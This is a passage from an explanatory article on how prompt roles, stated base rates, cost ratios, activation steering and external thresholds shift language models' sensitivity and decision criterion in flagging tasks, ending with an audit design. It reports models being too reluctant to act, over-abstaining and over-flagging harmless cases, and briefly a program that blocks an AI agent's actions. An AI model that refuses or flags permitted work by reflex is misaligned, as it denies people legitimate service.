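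The criterion moved in 48 of the 72 comparisons, always toward answering "AI" when the stated share was higher, and 42 of those shifts were statistically reliable. It didn't move in the other 24 because the model gave nearly every text the same answer, whichever share the prompt stated. A model that already flags almost everyone, or almost no one, may also be unresponsive to a stated crime rate.

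When the criterion did move, it often moved too little or too much. Raising the base rate from 20% to 80% changes the odds from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1, so an ideal judge would multiply its odds for each text by 16. Models that had only been through initial training typically multiplied them by between 1.2 and 4, while five of the six assistant versions multiplied them by between about 40 and more than 50,000. Naming the human share first in the sentence reduced the multiplier for the assistant version of Gemma 3 4B from about 42,000 to about 270. Assistant versions gave more extreme odds in general, so only part of their larger increase is a special sensitivity to base rates.

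If stating a true base rate moves the threshold at all, it will therefore probably move it in the right direction, but an operator can't assume it will move it by the right amount. Laubrock also didn't test shares anywhere near 1 in 1,000.

### What changes sensitivity and what changes the criterion

The October 2026 study by Dong and colleagues shows more directly how to change one measure without the other. Their humidifier questions come from a test called FLIPACT, which computes how strongly the facts favour acting. It represents a room's state as a number, such as −2 for very dry, 0 for normal and 3 for dangerously wet. A humidifier adds 2 and an industrial dehumidifier subtracts 3. The evidence score is how much closer to normal the tool brings the room, so the humidifier scores +2 in the very dry room and −2 in the dangerously wet one. The model needs the same knowledge about humidifiers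 for both rooms.

Dong and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − τ)))

Here, s is the evidence score. The slope, a, measures sensitivity, because a model that distinguishes good actions from bad ones switches quickly from No to Yes as the score rises. The criterion, τ, is the score at which the fitted curve reaches 50% Yes. Since acting is right whenever s is above zero, a positive τ means the model is too reluctant to act.

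The researchers estimated the sensitivity and criterion of 44 open models. Within a family, larger models were generally more sensitive, but size didn't determine the criterion. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, so an operator who installs an update may get a model that is much more likely to act.

The models also responded to whether the evidence favoured acting, but not to how strongly it did. Of the 21 models with the most reliable criteria, none output Yes reliably more often at a score of +3 than at +1. It is unknown whether this holds for judgments about people. If it does, a model may respond to a likelihood ratio of 3 much as it does to a ratio of 300, and be unable to apply a threshold of 20 by itself.

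Dong and colleagues tried three interventions. The first was activation steering, the method Zhou used to add fear, but with a direction taken from the models' own Yes and No answers. On a separate test of tool use, steering moved the criterion toward acting in five models, although in two the effect was small and failed a further check. They then trained four models to imitate their own steered copies, which made the shift permanent. Finally, they trained the same four models on the correct answers. The table shows the results of both kinds of training for Qwen3-8B.

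| Qwen3-8B | Sensitivity (a) | Criterion (τ) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.47 | +2.33 | 60% |
| Trained to imitate its steered copy | 0.55 | −2.11 | 64% |
| Trained on correct answers | 1.09 | −0.02 | 78% |

Imitating a steered copy made all four models more likely to act without significantly changing their sensitivity. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity in all four, brought the criterion close to zero and improved accuracy by 17 to 24 points.

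The change in readiness carried over to six other benchmarks, but the gain in sensitivity did not do so consistently. If suspicion works the same way, training a model to flag more phishing could make it readier to accuse people in other settings, while teaching it to recognise phishing might not help it recognise burglars.

Changing a model's criterion helps only if the change goes in the right direction. In tests of five models on five benchmarks, steering the models toward acting lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of the 25 combinations. When the researchers used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength, only one combination got worse. This correction needs few labelled examples, but steering requires access to the model's internals, which most companies that rent a model don't have.

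### Changing the prompt

Deleting a job title is easy, but there is little evidence that it helps. In Hu and colleagues' study, the title "safety monitor" led to seven more refusals across 79 prompts, while an FBI persona made no meaningful difference to Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ji and colleagues found that roles can add expert detail, so deleting the title might also remove some of that detail. A sentence such as "Err on the side of caution" is a better candidate for deletion, because it is an instruction to lower the model's threshold by an unspecified amount.

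An operator could replace that sentence with a statement of how bad each kind of error actually is. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 70B. The models judged whether 768 patients were at high risk of diabetes, and the prompt stated how many times worse one kind of error was than the other. The worse a miss is relative to a false alarm, the more readily a model should answer "high".

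Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording behaved this way. These were the two larger models with the original wording, and both failed when the researchers rephrased the sentence. When the prompt didn't mention costs, the four models wrongly classified 51% to 72% of healthy patients as high risk.

Yamin and colleagues had better results with newer models. They told the models how bad a miss was relative to a false alarm, using seven ratios that ranged from 100 times as bad to one-hundredth as bad. GPT-5.4 followed the ratios closely. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models did too when they reasoned before answering, but they barely adjusted with reasoning off or at its minimum. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction, but by less than the ratios required. Stating the ratio is therefore more promising for a strong reasoning model than for the small, fast models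 that a company might use to sort email.

Naming concrete evidence to look for can help a model tell harmful cases from harmless ones, which stating how serious each kind of error is can't do. But the domain check in the phishing experiment failed when legitimate emails linked to outside services. An operator who writes such a rule therefore needs to know the work well and test the rule on harmless cases that it might wrongly flag.

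Labelled examples can also show a model what to look for. When Laubrock put 16 of them in the prompt, d' rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on short chat messages and 4 of 6 on textbook summaries. Two examples hardly helped. Laubrock also trained a model on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. Its judgments of newspaper articles and textbook summaries improved, but it began to rate human-written chat messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones. As with the domain check, what the model had learned from one kind of text was misleading on another.

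### Setting the threshold outside the model

An operator can ask a model for a probability instead of a verdict and let ordinary software compare that probability with a threshold. This makes the threshold visible and easy to change. When a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should in theory flag anyone whose probability of being a threat exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. But *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that such a fixed threshold is unreliable when the probabilities are poorly calibrated.

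Poor calibration is common. In *JEV vs. LLMs*, Malik, Ahmad and Khalid (2026) had three language models and a decision program called Jev classify 1,500 emails from summaries of their features and state a confidence for each. Jev was the best calibrated, but its probabilities still differed from the real share of phishing by 16 percentage points on average, so a 2% threshold would mean little. Jev's precision and recall also imply that it flagged about 38% of the legitimate emails.

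The probabilities may also be too close together. In *One Word Opens the Gate* (2026), a similar program decided whether to block an AI agent's actions. On one task, lowering its threshold from 0.50 to 0.40 raised the share of harmless cases it blocked from 26% to 71%, and at 0.30 it blocked everything.

A threshold chosen from reviewed cases avoids some of these problems, because the scores only have to rank cases well. Yamin and colleagues found that most of their models were poorly calibrated but ranked patients very well. A randomly chosen emergency received a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. The phishing detector in *CyberCane* (2026) similarly flags an email if its risk score exceeds those of 99% of a set of known legitimate emails. This should keep the false positive rate near 1% even if the scores aren't true probabilities.

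This approach requires labelled cases that resemble the real ones. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) measured how many one small model needed. The model answered factual questions, and outside software withheld any answer whose adjusted probability of being right was below 75%. When 100 labelled questions were used to adjust the probabilities, the system scored worse than if it had never answered, but with 200 it scored better. In a separate test on 12 models, Moon adjusted the probabilities using one set of questions and applied them to a harder set, and the results were again worse than never answering. An operator would therefore need to recheck the threshold whenever the visitors, the emails or the model changed.

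### Allowing "unclear" and using human reviewers

A model that must answer "threat" or "harmless" has to guess when the footage shows too little. Allowing "unclear" removes the need to guess, but a model may then use that answer far too often. Moon told the 12 small models to answer a question only if their chance of being right exceeded a given threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point, though it should have made them decline more.

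So giving the models the option to decline changed their behavior, but the conditions for using it did not. Larger and newer models may do better. Moon cites an earlier study in which four frontier models declined more often as the figure rose, though they still answered too many questions.

Software can also define what counts as unclear. *CyberCane* has a second, lower threshold and sends emails that score between the two to a human reviewer. With a 1% limit on false positives, it sets the second threshold so that 8% of legitimate emails score above it. Out of 10,000 legitimate emails, it would flag about 100 and send about 700 for review.

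Human reviewers are useful only if they have time to look properly. In the doorbell example, the best threshold flags about 310 people in 100,000. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 10 hours, while reviewing everyone flagged at the guard's threshold would take about 1,340 hours. Reviewers may also trust the model too much. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which doctors frequently failed to notice a model's mistakes.

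Reviewers help most when they have information the model lacks, such as the backup schedule or which tenants are expecting guests. A second model can also act as the reviewer, as the Judge did in AIDA, though this takes extra computing time.

### An audit for role effects

An operator can find out how a role affects a particular system by running the same cases through every combination of a few prompt changes. Three changes would be enough for the doorbell camera.

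| Part of the prompt | Versions |
|---|---|
| Role | None; "You are a property manager"; "You are a security guard" |
| Instruction | "Answer in plain English"; "If in doubt, raise the alarm" |
| Base rate | Not stated; 1 in 1,000; 1 in 20 |

This gives 18 prompts. They include the property manager and the plain-English instruction because any longer prompt may raise false positives, as every longer prompt did in the phishing experiment. The effect of the security title is the difference between the guard and the property manager when both have the plain-English instruction. The other prompts show whether a caution instruction or a stated base rate increases or reduces that effect.

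The auditor should ask the same question throughout and allow three answers: "threat", "harmless" and "unclear". "Unclear" should be reported separately, since counting it as either of the other answers would distort the error rates. Repeating some cases with the question reversed would help catch a model that tends to answer No regardless of the question. Asking for a probability in a separate conversation, as Yamin and colleagues did, would help show whether a role changes how likely the model thinks a threat is or how it weighs missed threats against false alarms.

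The harmless cases in the audit should be typical of the real work, including awkward ones such as guests who try the door handle. Threats can be much more common in the audit than in life, because the hit rate and the false positive rate don't depend on the share of cases that are threats. The auditor can then calculate precision from those two rates and the real base rate.

For each prompt, the audit should report the hit rate, the false positive rate, d' and c, because a single summary score can hide a high false positive rate. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), ten models looked for employees who were threats to their own company. Eight got the same final score, and all eight wrongly accused an employee who had been the victim of a phone scam. But six of the eight had false positive rates of 2.3% or less on ordinary activity, while Llama 3.3 70B's was 81.3%.

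The number of harmless cases determines how small a difference the audit can detect. Suppose that the false positive rate is 4% with one prompt and 7% with another, roughly the difference between Gupta and Tanwisuth's "answer" and "refuse" prompts. If each prompt gets its own sample of cases, the number needed per prompt is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.07 × 0.93) / (0.07 − 0.04)² ≈ 900

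The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With 250 harmless cases per prompt, the chance of detecting a real difference would be only about 31%.

An auditor needs fewer cases when running the same ones through both prompts than when using separate cases for each, because they can count the verdicts that changed. If the guard prompt only adds flags, about 260 harmless cases are enough. If it adds flags in 5% of cases and removes them in 2%, the auditor needs about 600.

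Changes in d' are harder to measure. Zhou treated a change as a pure shift of criterion if c moved by more than 0.10 and d' by no more than 0.10. But even with independent samples of 900 threats and 900 harmless cases per prompt, the difference in d' has a standard error of about 0.12. An auditor using Zhou's limit needs several thousand cases of each kind.

Measuring a very low false positive rate also requires a large sample. If a model flags none of 900 harmless people, its true rate could still be as high as 0.33%, slightly above the rate at the best threshold in the doorbell example. An audit of this size can therefore show that one prompt is worse than another without showing that either is good enough to use.
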